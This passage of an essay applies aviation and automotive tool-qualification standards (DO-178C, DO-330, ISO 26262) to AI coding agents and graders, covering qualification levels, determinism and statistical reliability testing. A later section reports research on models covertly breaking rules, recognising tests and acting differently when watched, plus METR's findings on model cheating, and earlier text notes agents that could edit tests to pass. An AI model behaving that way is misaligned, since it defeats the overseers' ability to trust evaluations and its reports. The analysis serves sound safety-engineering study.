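| | It only marks the finished model's exam | 3, or 2 if other checks stop | TQL-5 or TQL-4 |

The agent that writes training code affects the model indirectly, through a script that is itself a tool. DO-330 has a separate rule for tools that build other tools, which puts the agent at the same qualification level as the script.

The test-writing agent shows how a tool can move to a different criterion even though the tool itself stays the same. Pothon gives a similar conventional tool, a program that turns test cases into test procedures, as an example of criterion 3. At first the imaginary developer uses its agent in a similar way, and an engineer compares each test script the agent writes with its requirement. After some months in which every test passes, a manager decides that the engineer no longer needs to read the scripts.

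The agent now falls under criterion 2, although its code has not changed. The manager dropped the engineer's review, the step most likely to catch the reworded exam problems, based on tests that missed the same cases as the script.

The table is also hard to apply in practice because one coding agent often writes the code, writes the tests and reviews the result, and it may be able to edit any of the files. An agent that can change the script to make a test pass could insert an error, however the developer classifies it. DO-330 lets a company qualify the functions of one tool at different levels only if the company can show that the less strictly qualified functions can't affect the output of the others. Otherwise, the strictest level applies to all of them.

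Some designs for AI tools already move in this direction. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for writing car software whose rule checker is a separate tool. Engineers can run it themselves on any code, so they don't depend on the agent to run it. In most coding agents, checking is an internal step, and the agent decides when to do it. To claim a lower qualification level for the checker, a company would still have to show that the agent can't alter it.

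### A general-purpose model has no list of failures

Level A was a large assumption. Engineers assign aircraft software its level knowing which aircraft it will fly on, what it will control and how it could fail. Nobody has assigned a level this way to a general-purpose model, and without a software level the developer can't use the first two rows of the table.

Deciding how strictly to qualify a tool seems quite feasible when it has a single known use. A code-repair model might report a fault as fixed when it isn't, introduce a security hole while fixing something else, or delete a valid test. The worst of these failures would waste a student's evening, but the same failure in infusion pump software could kill a patient. The developer of a general-purpose model sells to students, pump makers and many others, and often doesn't learn what they use it for.

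One answer is to set the level by the worst use the developer permits. Aviation similarly sets it by the worst failure, but this approach would put nearly every tool at a large AI company at the top of the table. The developer would then have a strong reason to restrict what customers may do with the model, or to build separate models for dangerous uses. Aircraft makers face a similar choice when they decide which functions to put into a Level A program.

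### Capability thresholds as a substitute

AI developers do have scales of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without a person |
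| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

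High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, which concern chemical and biological weapons, are also capability thresholds.

OpenAI decides where its thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed them. An internal group of its leaders approves descriptions of how harm could occur and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It then said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the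 first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

An aircraft maker's engineers also classify their own product, but they use the regulator's published classes. The nearest equivalent in AI is still a proposal. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants developers to adopt common thresholds but has left open where the limit should be.

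The more basic problem is that these thresholds measure capability, which is what a model can do when it works, whereas a failure condition describes something going wrong, such as a warning that stays off when the aircraft is too slow. A model may reach High in cybersecurity because every tool that helped build it worked perfectly. A code-repair model trained with the faulty grader could delete the pump maker's tests and still score below High in every area. A developer that set tool levels by these thresholds would give that grader the least scrutiny.

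OpenAI also sets a higher threshold for harm than aviation does. It calls harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Aviation classes the loss of an airliner with 200 people on board as catastrophic and assigns Level A to software whose failure could cause it, but that loss would fall well short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms by other means, so this difference is not a criticism of the framework for its own purpose.

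The timing also differs. Aircraft engineers assign the software level before anyone writes the software, so they know how strictly to treat the tools. A developer measures a model's capabilities after at least partly training it, when the coding agents and graders have already done much of their work. Software levels also determine how thoroughly people check the code, whereas the responses OpenAI lists for each capability threshold are mostly security controls and safeguards against misuse. At the Critical threshold, the response includes halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls and safeguards.

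Other parts of OpenAI's documents come closer to a list of failures. The framework lists "Undermining Safeguards" as an area for further research and gives as one example a model that plants vulnerabilities in a safeguard's code. For a coding agent, that would be a deliberate criterion 1 error. Safety engineers could also extend the process for developing risk scenarios described in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover ordinary failures.

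Until somebody does that work, a developer could reasonably use the thresholds only to justify stricter qualification. If it expects a model to reach High, it should treat the tools that build the model as strictly as tools for Level A software. If it expects the model to stay below High, however, it has learned very little about how much harm a faulty tool could do, so it still needs to look at the model's uses.

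### How the car industry grades its tools

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, relies less on a classification of harm to grade tools. This standard is also sold, so the account here comes from companies that work with it. Analog Devices, a chip maker, describes two judgements. The first is tool impact, which is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction in the tool couldn't introduce or miss an error in a safety-related product, and TI2 otherwise. The second is tool error detection, which is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

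Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL), as set out in Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, and TCL3 is the strictest level. According to Semiconductor Engineering, most tools are TI2 because they can introduce an error or miss one. The level therefore usually depends on how likely a tool's errors are to be detected. A code generator and a checker can end up at the same level, whereas DO-178C's criteria would generally put them at different levels.

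The car scheme considers harm at a later stage. For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods, and the software company itemis explains that the recommended method depends on the ASIL, the car industry's counterpart to the software level. A developer can therefore work out a tool's confidence level without deciding how serious the worst failure would be, but must decide that before choosing the right qualification method.

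DO-178C mostly treats detection as a yes-or-no question. If someone verifies the tool's output in full, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the table applies. DO-330 does include guidance on lowering a tool's level where other activities would probably have caught the same errors, but the company has to agree this with the authorities. Pothon noted that companies had found the equivalent passage in DO-178B hard to apply and doubted whether the new one would be easier.

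### One coding agent under both schemes

The two schemes lead to different results for the agent that wrote the script to remove exam problems. Under ISO 26262, the agent is TI2 if the code-repair model is safety-related, because the script could let exam problems through. Suppose the developer is considering three ways to handle the script.

| What happens to the script | DO-178C, Level A | DO-178C, Level D | ISO 26262 |
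|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer compares all of it with the requirement | Not qualified | Not qualified | TD1, so TCL1: not qualified |
| An unqualified AI reviewer reads it, and independently written tests run | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TD2, so TCL2 |
| Only the test-writing agent's tests run | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TD3, so TCL3 |

Under both schemes, the agent does not need to be qualified because the engineer reviews its work. *Generation and Verification* describes such review as normal in safety-critical car software, where people review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards. To claim TD1, the AI developer would still need evidence that its reviewers find errors.

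Suppose the developer evaluates the AI reviewer by planting 40 errors in similar scripts, and the reviewer and the tests together catch 28. That is 70%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over 50% to just over 80%. Medium confidence seems a fair description. Under DO-178C's table, the agent stays at the same level as if only the weak tests had run, because an unqualified reviewer earns no certification credit.

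ISO 26262 gives the developer a reason to improve its checks even where it can't make them complete, which suits AI tools rather well. It also gives the developer a reason to rate those checks too optimistically, because calling the same 70% detection rate "high confidence" would move the agent to TCL1, where it needs no qualification. An AI developer that adopted this scheme would need to agree on a fixed detection rate for each grade before the test, and to measure detection using errors chosen by somebody outside the team.

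## Producing the evidence for a conventional tool

Once a company knows a tool's qualification level, it has to produce the evidence for that level. The committee based DO-330 on DO-178, so the process looks much like the one for aircraft software, with requirements, a design, code and tests. The main difference is that two parties share the work. The tool's user is the team that relies on the tool in an aircraft project, and the tool's developer is the team that built it. They may belong to the same company, or the user may be the developer's customer.

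### From the need to the final report

Suppose the team working on the low-speed warning wants to draw its logic as a diagram and use a code generator to turn the diagram into source code. The software is Level A and nobody will review the generated code, so the generator must be qualified at TQL-1. DO-330's steps, as Pothon explains them, would go roughly as follows.

The user first names the generator, its tool qualification level and the certification credit sought, with reasons, in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. This plan tells the authority how the company intends to meet its objectives. The user then writes the Tool Operational Requirements (TOR), which set out what the generator must do in this project. For example, the user might require the generator to turn any diagram that follows the team's drawing rules into C code with the same behaviour, on a particular workstation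 and operating system.

The developer plans the work and turns the TOR into more detailed tool requirements. The TOR can leave out functions the user doesn't need, but the tool requirements must describe everything the tool does. If a code generator can also print diagrams, for example, the developer has to show that printing can't affect the code. The tool requirements for a code generator also include a translation rule for every symbol a diagram may contain. The developer then designs and writes the tool.

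Next, the developer reviews each of these products and tests the finished tool. At TQL-1, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, as they must for Level A flight software. This means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the generator should stop with an error if a symbol needs an input and nothing is connected to it. In one test, both conditions are true and the generator should stop with the error. In two more, one condition or the other is false and there should be no error.

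Most tools also depend on software that their developer didn't write, such as the operating system's routines for opening files or allocating memory. DO-330 calls these external components. The developer must identify them in the design, and at TQL-1 the developer's tests must exercise every external function that the tool uses.

The user then installs the generator where it will be used and tests it there. The developer's test machines should resemble the user's, but the user is responsible for showing that the tool works in its real environment. This division of responsibility also makes it easier to introduce a new workstation later, because the user can often repeat its own checks without involving the developer.

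At this stage, DO-330 requires the user to validate the tool as well as verify it. Verification shows that the generator meets the TOR, while validation shows that the TOR cover what the project needs. The low-speed counter has to remember its previous value, so its diagram needs a symbol for memory. If the user left that symbol out of the TOR, the generator could meet them in full and still mistranslate the counter. DO-178C has no equivalent step for flight software, because the engineers responsible for the aircraft's systems validate the software's requirements.

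Finally, the user submits a Tool Accomplishment Summary to the authority, describing how far the tool complies with its plan and listing its remaining defects. Even at TQL-5, the user must check whether any known defects could affect the project. The authority accepts the tool only for use on that project, so no tool is qualified in general.

### Splitting the work for a bought tool

A vendor can't develop a tool from a customer's TOR if the tool existed before the customer's project. DO-330 therefore lets the vendor write a general version, the developer-TOR, and build and verify the tool against that. The customer's TOR then refer to the developer-TOR and add the project's needs and limits.

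| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide that the tool needs qualifying, and at what level | User |
| Plan the work | Each party for its own part |
| Write the TOR | Developer writes the general version, user completes it |
| Write the tool requirements, design and code, and verify them | Developer |
| Check the finished tool against the developer-TOR | Developer |
| Install the tool in the project | User |
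| Validate the full TOR and the installed tool | User |
| Control versions and assure quality | Each party for its own part |
| Deal with the authority | User |

Vendors sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit. Zhou, Chen and Zhang (2023) say in *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* that most airborne software projects in China rely on such kits. Buying a kit doesn't transfer the responsibility to the vendor. Ibrahim and Durak (2021), in *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330*, put the burden on the organisation that qualifies the tool, because a tool's reliability depends on how people use it. For instance, a kit that covers a tool with one set of options provides little evidence about the same tool with a different set.

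### The lightest and strictest levels

Zhou and colleagues count the objectives at each level, and Ibrahim and Durak summarise what each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | 14 | 2 | TOR, checks of the installed tool, basic version control and quality assurance |
| TQL-4 | 38 | 2 | Full tool requirements, development plans, tests against those requirements |
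| TQL-3 | 70 | 5 | Detailed requirements, standards for design and code, statement coverage |
| TQL-2 | 74 | 22 | Independent verification, decision coverage |
| TQL-1 | 76 | 35 | More independence, modified condition/decision coverage, verification of external components |

TQL-1 requires about as much as Level A does for flight software. Level A has 71 objectives and TQL-1 has slightly more, but seven of TQL-1's concern the user's own steps, such as installing the tool. TQL-1 is lighter in other respects. For example, DO-330 doesn't require the developer to look for machine code that can't be traced to the tool's source code.

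At TQL-5, the user can meet every objective without any data from the tool's developer. The user treats the tool as a black box, writes down what it must do for the project and shows that the installed tool does it. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), the user doesn't need a separate qualification plan. Without one, the main certification plan must describe the tool, the evidence the user will produce, who is responsible for what, and anything unusual about the qualification.

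Zhou and colleagues describe their own TQL-5 project, a tool for testing Level C software in an airliner's weather radar. The tool replaced manual testing by sending data to the radar software over a fibre-optic link and capturing the replies. The team wrote the TOR from the radar's system requirements, software requirements and interface documents, and included failure modes and abnormal inputs. They tested the tool with automated scripts and had people review the results.

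One difficulty was that the tool ran on Windows and included standard library functions it never used. The team planned to show by analysis that these functions could not put wrong information into the tool's files or onto the tester's screen. When the paper appeared, the team had submitted its plan for the first review but had not yet written the final summary. The case therefore shows that a small team can do the work, but it does not show that an authority accepted the result.

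### What a qualified code generator proves

KCG, part of SCADE Suite, is probably the best-known qualified code generator. Engineers model a program with data-flow diagrams and state machines, and KCG translates the model into C. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), the vendor's handbook, says the company develops KCG to TQL-1 so that customers can use the generated code in Level A software without verifying it.

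Pothon sums up what qualification has to show as "What is in the model is in the code". The argument is that the tool requirements define every translation rule, reviewers have checked that the rules are correct, and tests show that the tool follows them. If the argument succeeds, the company can claim credit for the six objectives that a review of the source code would otherwise have to meet. The company still has to measure the generated code's running time and memory use, and confirm that it ran the generator on every part of the model.

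Qualifying the code generator does not show that the model is correct. If an engineer draws the low-speed warning with a count of five instead of six, even a perfect generator will write code that counts to five. The team still has to compare the model with the high-level requirement by review, simulation or proof.

The generator also has to handle abnormal situations. A flight program should keep working if it receives bad data, but DO-330 allows a code generator to stop, provided it doesn't leave behind wrong code that looks usable. From TQL-4 upward, the tool requirements list the ways the tool could fail and define its response to each, and the developer tests those responses. The developer may instead define one general response to anything abnormal, but then needs extra tests to show that it works.

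*Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), a study for the FAA, lists failures that such an analysis might consider, including an operating system fault during generation, wrong settings, a mismatch with the aircraft's computer, and a memory overflow that corrupts the code. For example, if the disk fills up while the tool is generating code for the low-speed warning, the tool might be required to delete the partial file and report an error. A test would fill the disk and check that no file remains.

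KCG's documents also show how a vendor can protect its trade secrets. Customers receive the qualification plan, the TOR, the accomplishment summary and lists of the exact software versions. Ansys keeps the design, source code and test cases at its own offices, where certification authorities can audit them.

### Three ways to claim credit for testing

A qualified generator replaces the source code review, but the company also has to test the executable code against the low-level requirements. When a team generates code from a model, the model often contains those requirements. An appendix to DO-330, FAQ D.8, considers whether the team must still write tests from the model for every new version of the software. Pothon outlines its three scenarios:

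- **Tests from the model.** The team writes test cases from the low-level requirements, as it would for code written by hand.
- **Tests from the requirements behind the model.** The team writes test cases from the requirements it used to build the model, and uses them to cover the low-level requirements too.
- **Tests of representative models.** The team relies on the generator's qualification and on tests of sample models chosen to represent everything the project will feed into it.

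The representative models save the most work because the team can test them once, during tool qualification, instead of repeating the tests for every version of the flight software. But the team has to show that these models test the code as well as ordinary low-level tests would.

All three scenarios concern only the tests for low-level requirements. The team still tests the executable against the high-level requirements, and those tests could reveal the wrong count.

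Dropping the usual low-level tests also removes some of the evidence that the compiler works, since the generator's qualification covers only the step from model to source code. Ansys sells a set of tests to fill this gap. It contains sample C code with every basic construct that KCG can generate, along with many combinations of them. The customer compiles the sample with the project's compiler and settings, runs it on the type of computer used in the aircraft and compares the results with the expected ones. The customer must also check that its model is no more complex than the samples, for instance in how deeply it nests structures. If the model is more complex, the customer has to extend the tests or split up the model.

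This argument is demanding, but it can work because KCG generates only a small, known subset of C. The code has no unbounded loops or dynamic memory allocation, for example. Ansys can therefore list the kinds of code KCG might produce and test a sample of each.

### Why companies have qualified so few generators

When DO-178B was still in force, Kornecki's research team looked for qualified development tools (now called criterion 1 tools) and found "only a handful". Most of its information came from personal contacts and word of mouth, because companies kept their qualification data private and nobody maintained a central list. The true number may have been higher, but the people the team consulted gave consistent reasons for not qualifying tools.

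The most important reason not to qualify a development tool was that a company could verify the tool's output instead. DO-178B already required verification after each step, so qualifying a generator meant a great deal of extra work for the same result. A development tool had to meet the same objectives as the flight software it helped to build. Vendors were often unwilling to disclose how their tools worked, and some had no suitable records to disclose. A company also couldn't count on reusing the qualification, and the study reports that aviation's development methods typically lasted no longer than two aircraft programmes. Some companies started to qualify a tool and gave up when they saw the cost.

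The tools that passed qualification were usually small programs that a company had written for itself. Such a program might translate a file from one format to another, so the company could test almost every case. When companies qualified a large commercial product, they qualified only one of its functions, such as code generation.

DO-330 made the process clearer, but qualification is still expensive. Zhou and colleagues say that few tools are qualified at TQL-4 or above because doing so costs three to ten times as much as at TQL-5. They attribute that figure to Ibrahim and Durak. Some companies still prefer to check a tool's output rather than qualify the tool. Ibrahim and Durak describe a team that considered the TargetLink code generator too difficult to qualify, so it used two qualified tools to verify the generated code instead.

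More qualified generators now exist, although most of the information about them comes from vendors. Earlier versions of KCG had already qualified for Level A under DO-178B, according to Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) describes how Thales qualified its own generator at TQL-2 for a Level B avionics project. AdaCore offers a TQL-1 generator, QGen, and provides subscribers with a new qualification kit every year, according to I-Connect007's *Collins Aerospace Selects AdaCore’s QGen Code Generator to Streamline Model-Based Development*.

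A vendor can spread the cost over many customers, which an aircraft company with a single project can't do. The possible savings are also large. Ansys says verification can take up to 80% of the development budget for high-integrity software, though it has an interest in a high figure. Qualification seems to make economic sense when a tool does one well-defined job and many projects use it with little change. The generators named here all translate one precise notation into another, whereas a coding agent has to work out what an engineer meant by a sentence in English.

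### The safety record

Airliners have flown with software approved under DO-178B and DO-178C for decades, and software has rarely caused a fatal accident. The most serious exception is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but investigators criticized those requirements and the safety assessment behind them, which DO-178C leaves to other processes.

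Other cases involved errors closer to the software itself. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than a hundred people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight-control computers' algorithm couldn't handle a particular pattern of false sensor readings. In 2015, the FAA issued an order about the Boeing 787 after laboratory tests showed that a software counter would overflow if the aircraft's power stayed on for 248 days. The overflow could shut down the generators. Nobody was hurt, but the approval process had missed the error.

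No public investigation seems to have traced an airliner accident to a faulty code generator or checker. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for tool qualification, because companies have qualified few criterion 1 tools and still test the software those tools produce. An investigator who found a mistake in the flight software might also have no reason to ask which tool had introduced or missed it.

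John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, and Holloway object more broadly that people have observed the standard's success without explaining it. Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, but they also duplicate critical systems, employ experienced engineers, train pilots to handle failures and investigate incidents. No comparable fleet exists whose makers did all of this without the standard, so nobody can say how much of the safety record is due to the standard's objectives.

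This matters less to an aircraft maker, which can keep doing everything that seems to have worked. An AI developer that adopted only the tool rules would have much less reason to expect a similar record, because it might leave out the practices that produced it.

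## Whether a language model can supply the same evidence

A coding agent has two parts. One is an ordinary program that sends requests to a language model, runs the commands the model returns and saves the results. A company could qualify this program like any other tool. The other part is the model itself, which is harder to compare with a code generator.

A developer could produce some of the missing evidence with more work, so it is missing only in practice. Other evidence is missing in principle, because DO-330 requires information about something that a language model doesn't have. The table sorts the main evidence for a code-writing tool at TQL-1 on this basis.

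| Evidence | A code generator such as KCG | The model in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool requirements | A translation rule for every symbol | Fails in principle: nobody can list everything the model does |
| Tracing from requirements to code | Each rule leads to the code that carries it out | Fails in principle for the weights |
| Structural coverage | Reveals code that the tests never ran | Easy to measure, but shows little |
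| Repeatable output | Normal | Fails only in practice |
| Tests | A few cases can stand for every use of a rule | Can support only a statistical claim |
| Version control | Normal | Fails only in practice, if a vendor changes the model without notice |

### Tracing a requirement to the weights

DO-330 expects even the user's Tool Operational Requirements to be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent", according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS). A code generator can have complete requirements because its input language is small. For a coding agent, nobody can verify a broad requirement such as "write correct training code" without knowing what the engineer wanted, which changes with every request. A narrower requirement, such as removing reworded exam problems as well as exact copies, is verifiable, but the developer would need another one for every job that anyone might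 give the agent.

Even with perfect requirements, the developer couldn't trace them into the model. According to the FAA's comparison of DO-178B with DO-178C, tracing has to work in both directions. The company shows that some code implements each requirement and that each piece of code has a requirement behind it. The second check is how it finds functions that nobody asked for.

No group of weights implements only the requirement about reworded problems. Training makes small changes to many weights at once, and the same weights affect answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to particular concepts, and these may help explain individual mistakes. But nobody fully understands how any large model works, so a developer can't identify the weights that don't trace to any requirement.

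A developer might try treating the weights as data instead of code. DO-178C calls data files that control a program "parameter data items" and has rules for them. According to the FAA's comparison, the high-level requirements should specify the structure of such a file, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, its value. The developer can easily specify the number of weights and their numerical format. But no requirement about writing good code implies that a particular weight should be 0.013. The developer could instead require the weights to be whatever a given training program produces from given data. Anyone with the resources to repeat the training could verify this, but the check would show only that the developer has the right file.

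Structural coverage has a different problem because a language model meets it too easily. The program that runs a typical model does the same arithmetic for every word, so answering a single question executes nearly all of the code, and a developer could report almost complete statement coverage from that one test.

Pei and colleagues' *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed a measure intended to be more informative, which counts how many of a network's artificial neurons respond strongly in at least one test. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that, for networks that process images, tests designed to raise this count detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs. Holloway and Graydon call the reason a piece of evidence supports a conclusion its "warrant". The warrant for statement coverage is that a line of code that never ran could perform an untested function. A developer can measure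 a model's coverage but has no comparable warrant for treating it as evidence.

These failures rule out the less strict levels too. Even at TQL-4, the lowest level for a criterion 1 tool, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does. So a coding agent whose code nobody verifies can't supply the required evidence at any software level that has objectives.

### What aviation meant by a deterministic tool

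DO-178B allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools. Kornecki explains that this meant tools that always produce the same output for the same input in an unchanged environment. He notes that the definition doesn't consider how the tool generates its output. Read literally, it doesn't exclude a language model that always gives the same output for the same input under those conditions.

The FAA thought that people often read the rule too strictly. Its 2003 guidance for its own staff, Order 8110.49, describes a tool that lets engineers draw diagrams and stores them in internal tables. The user can't control the order of the table entries, and that order affects the output, so the same diagram may produce different files. The FAA was willing to treat such a tool as deterministic if the company could show that every possible variation was correct. But tools that affect the final executable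 program on the aircraft still had to produce exactly the same output every time.

That exception matters for AI tools. A coding agent writes source code that ends up in an executable, so the strict reading would probably have applied to it, whereas the looser one could have applied to a model that only checks code.

The looser reading wouldn't have made the agent much easier to qualify. In the FAA's example, the possible outputs differ only in the order of their contents, so a company can show that all of them are correct. An agent could write thousands of versions of the script that removes exam problems, some of them wrong. An engineer can check the version it wrote, but once the output has been verified, the agent doesn't need to be qualified.

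The FAA later withdrew this guidance when it replaced the order with Order 8110.49A and deleted chapters 5 to 16, including the chapter on tools. It is less clear what the standards themselves kept about determinism, because the free explanations contain little about it. According to the FAA's comparison, the committee deleted DO-178B's section on tool qualification data and referred companies to DO-330 instead. Pothon's account of DO-330's main principles doesn't include a determinism rule.

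Engineers still seem to expect tools to be deterministic, whatever the standard's current wording. In the slide deck *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, describes AI results as "always an approximation (probabilistic) and not deterministic". He considers this a poor fit with qualification and concludes that a person must stay involved until the standard changes.

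### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

The word "deterministic" can mean either that a tool gives the same output for the same input or that engineers can tell in advance that the output will be correct.

Developers can achieve the first with a language model. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program running it normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Developers can set the program to always pick the likeliest piece, which is known as temperature zero. In theory this makes the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't.

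*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

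The company asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

Reproducing a coding agent's work takes more than this, because the agent also reads files, runs commands and may search the web. The developer would have to restore the files, the environment in which the commands ran and any search results to the same state. This is tedious but ordinary engineering, and it would help an investigator find out how the agent had made a mistake.

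Making the agent repeatable wouldn't make it more reliable. If a perfectly repeatable agent leaves reworded exam problems in the practice set, it will do so every time it gets the same request. A slightly different request might produce a correct script or one with a different fault, and nobody has a rule for predicting which. KCG's translation rules make that kind of prediction possible. If the rule for a memory symbol is right and tests show that KCG follows it, engineers have good reason to expect the right code for that symbol in a diagram nobody has tested. Controlling rounding in a language model doesn't give developers a similar reason to trust its output on untested requests.

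### What 3,000 clean trials show

Without such rules, the developer can still give the agent many tasks and count the failures. The count is evidence, and a simple formula measures how strong it is.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails at a job. If the jobs are independent, the chance that it completes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, which the developer finds by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

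After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails at no more than 0.1% of jobs. An agent that fails at that rate would make 10 bad changes in every 10,000. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the developer then modifies the agent to fix the fault, the count should start again because the modified agent is a new agent.

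Lower failure rates quickly take too much work to demonstrate. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each result, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. Showing that the agent fails less than once in a million jobs would take three million trials, or nearly 300 years of one person's working time.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this limit in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a test would have to last three times as long, and running a thousand copies side by side would still take centuries. Butler and Finelli also considered workarounds, such as combining several independently written programs, and concluded that nobody could confirm the assumptions these methods depend on.

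Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 jobs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 is roughly 50%.

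These results help explain why DO-178C requires companies to build and check software in a certain way instead of measuring how often it fails. But they don't settle the question for coding agents, because a tool is compared with the work it replaces. If engineers leave a serious fault in one in every 200 scripts, an agent that does so in fewer than one in 1,000 is an improvement. I think this is the best argument for a statistical approach, and an AI developer can make it without showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

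But the argument has two weaknesses. First, an average can hide the failures that matter. The 10 bad changes in 10,000 might all come from one blind spot, whereas a team of engineers would probably make more varied mistakes. Those 10 changes might also all be in the scripts that decide what a model learns. Second, the rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the agent's real jobs. Results on short, self-contained scripts are weak evidence about changes to a large, badly documented training program. As the agent improves, engineers will also give it harder jobs than those in the test.

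### When the tool can recognise a test

A conventional tool normally gives a tester the same output as it gives anyone else. There are exceptions, such as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to recognise emissions tests. But somebody had to write that function, and a reviewer could have found it by tracing the code back to its requirements. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

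In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tested whether models would covertly break rules or withhold information, and trained them not to. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that a situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. In one experimental training run, the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

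These figures depend on what the models wrote. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one and behave no differently. The experiments also concerned covert behaviour, so they don't show that coding agents make fewer ordinary mistakes during tests. But they do show that a developer can't simply assume behaviour in tests is a fair sample of behaviour in use, and the rule of three depends on that assumption.

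Cheating also makes the score itself uncertain. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

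A tool that gets the expected result by cheating hasn't met its Tool Operational Requirements, so for qualification the developer should count the trial as a failure. Detecting cheating is harder than choosing this rule. If testers miss the cheating, the trial counts as a success and the agent appears more reliable than it is.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by testing the agent on its real work. DO-178B allowed something similar for conventional tools. According to Kornecki, a company could use a trial period in which people verified the tool's output and recorded and corrected its problems. An AI developer could pick 3,000 of the agent's finished changes at random and have engineers review each one. The agent couldn't treat those changes differently, because nobody would have chosen them until it had finished, and they would resemble its normal work.

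The reviewers would still miss some faults. If they catch 90%, a clean result bounds the failure rate at about 0.11% instead of 0.1%. The developer would also have to keep sampling after the trial, partly because the work will change and partly so that the agent cannot tell when the trial has ended.

### A narrow checker at TQL-5

A model that only checks one thing has much better prospects. Under criterion 3, it needs only TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. It therefore doesn't matter that the weights have no requirements, that the traces are missing or that the coverage figures are meaningless.

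Take the imaginary developer's rule that no exam problem may appear among the practice problems. After the script has removed the copies it can find, an engineer reads the remaining problems and looks for reworded ones. The developer wants a language model to take over this reading. Its Tool Operational Requirements might include the following:

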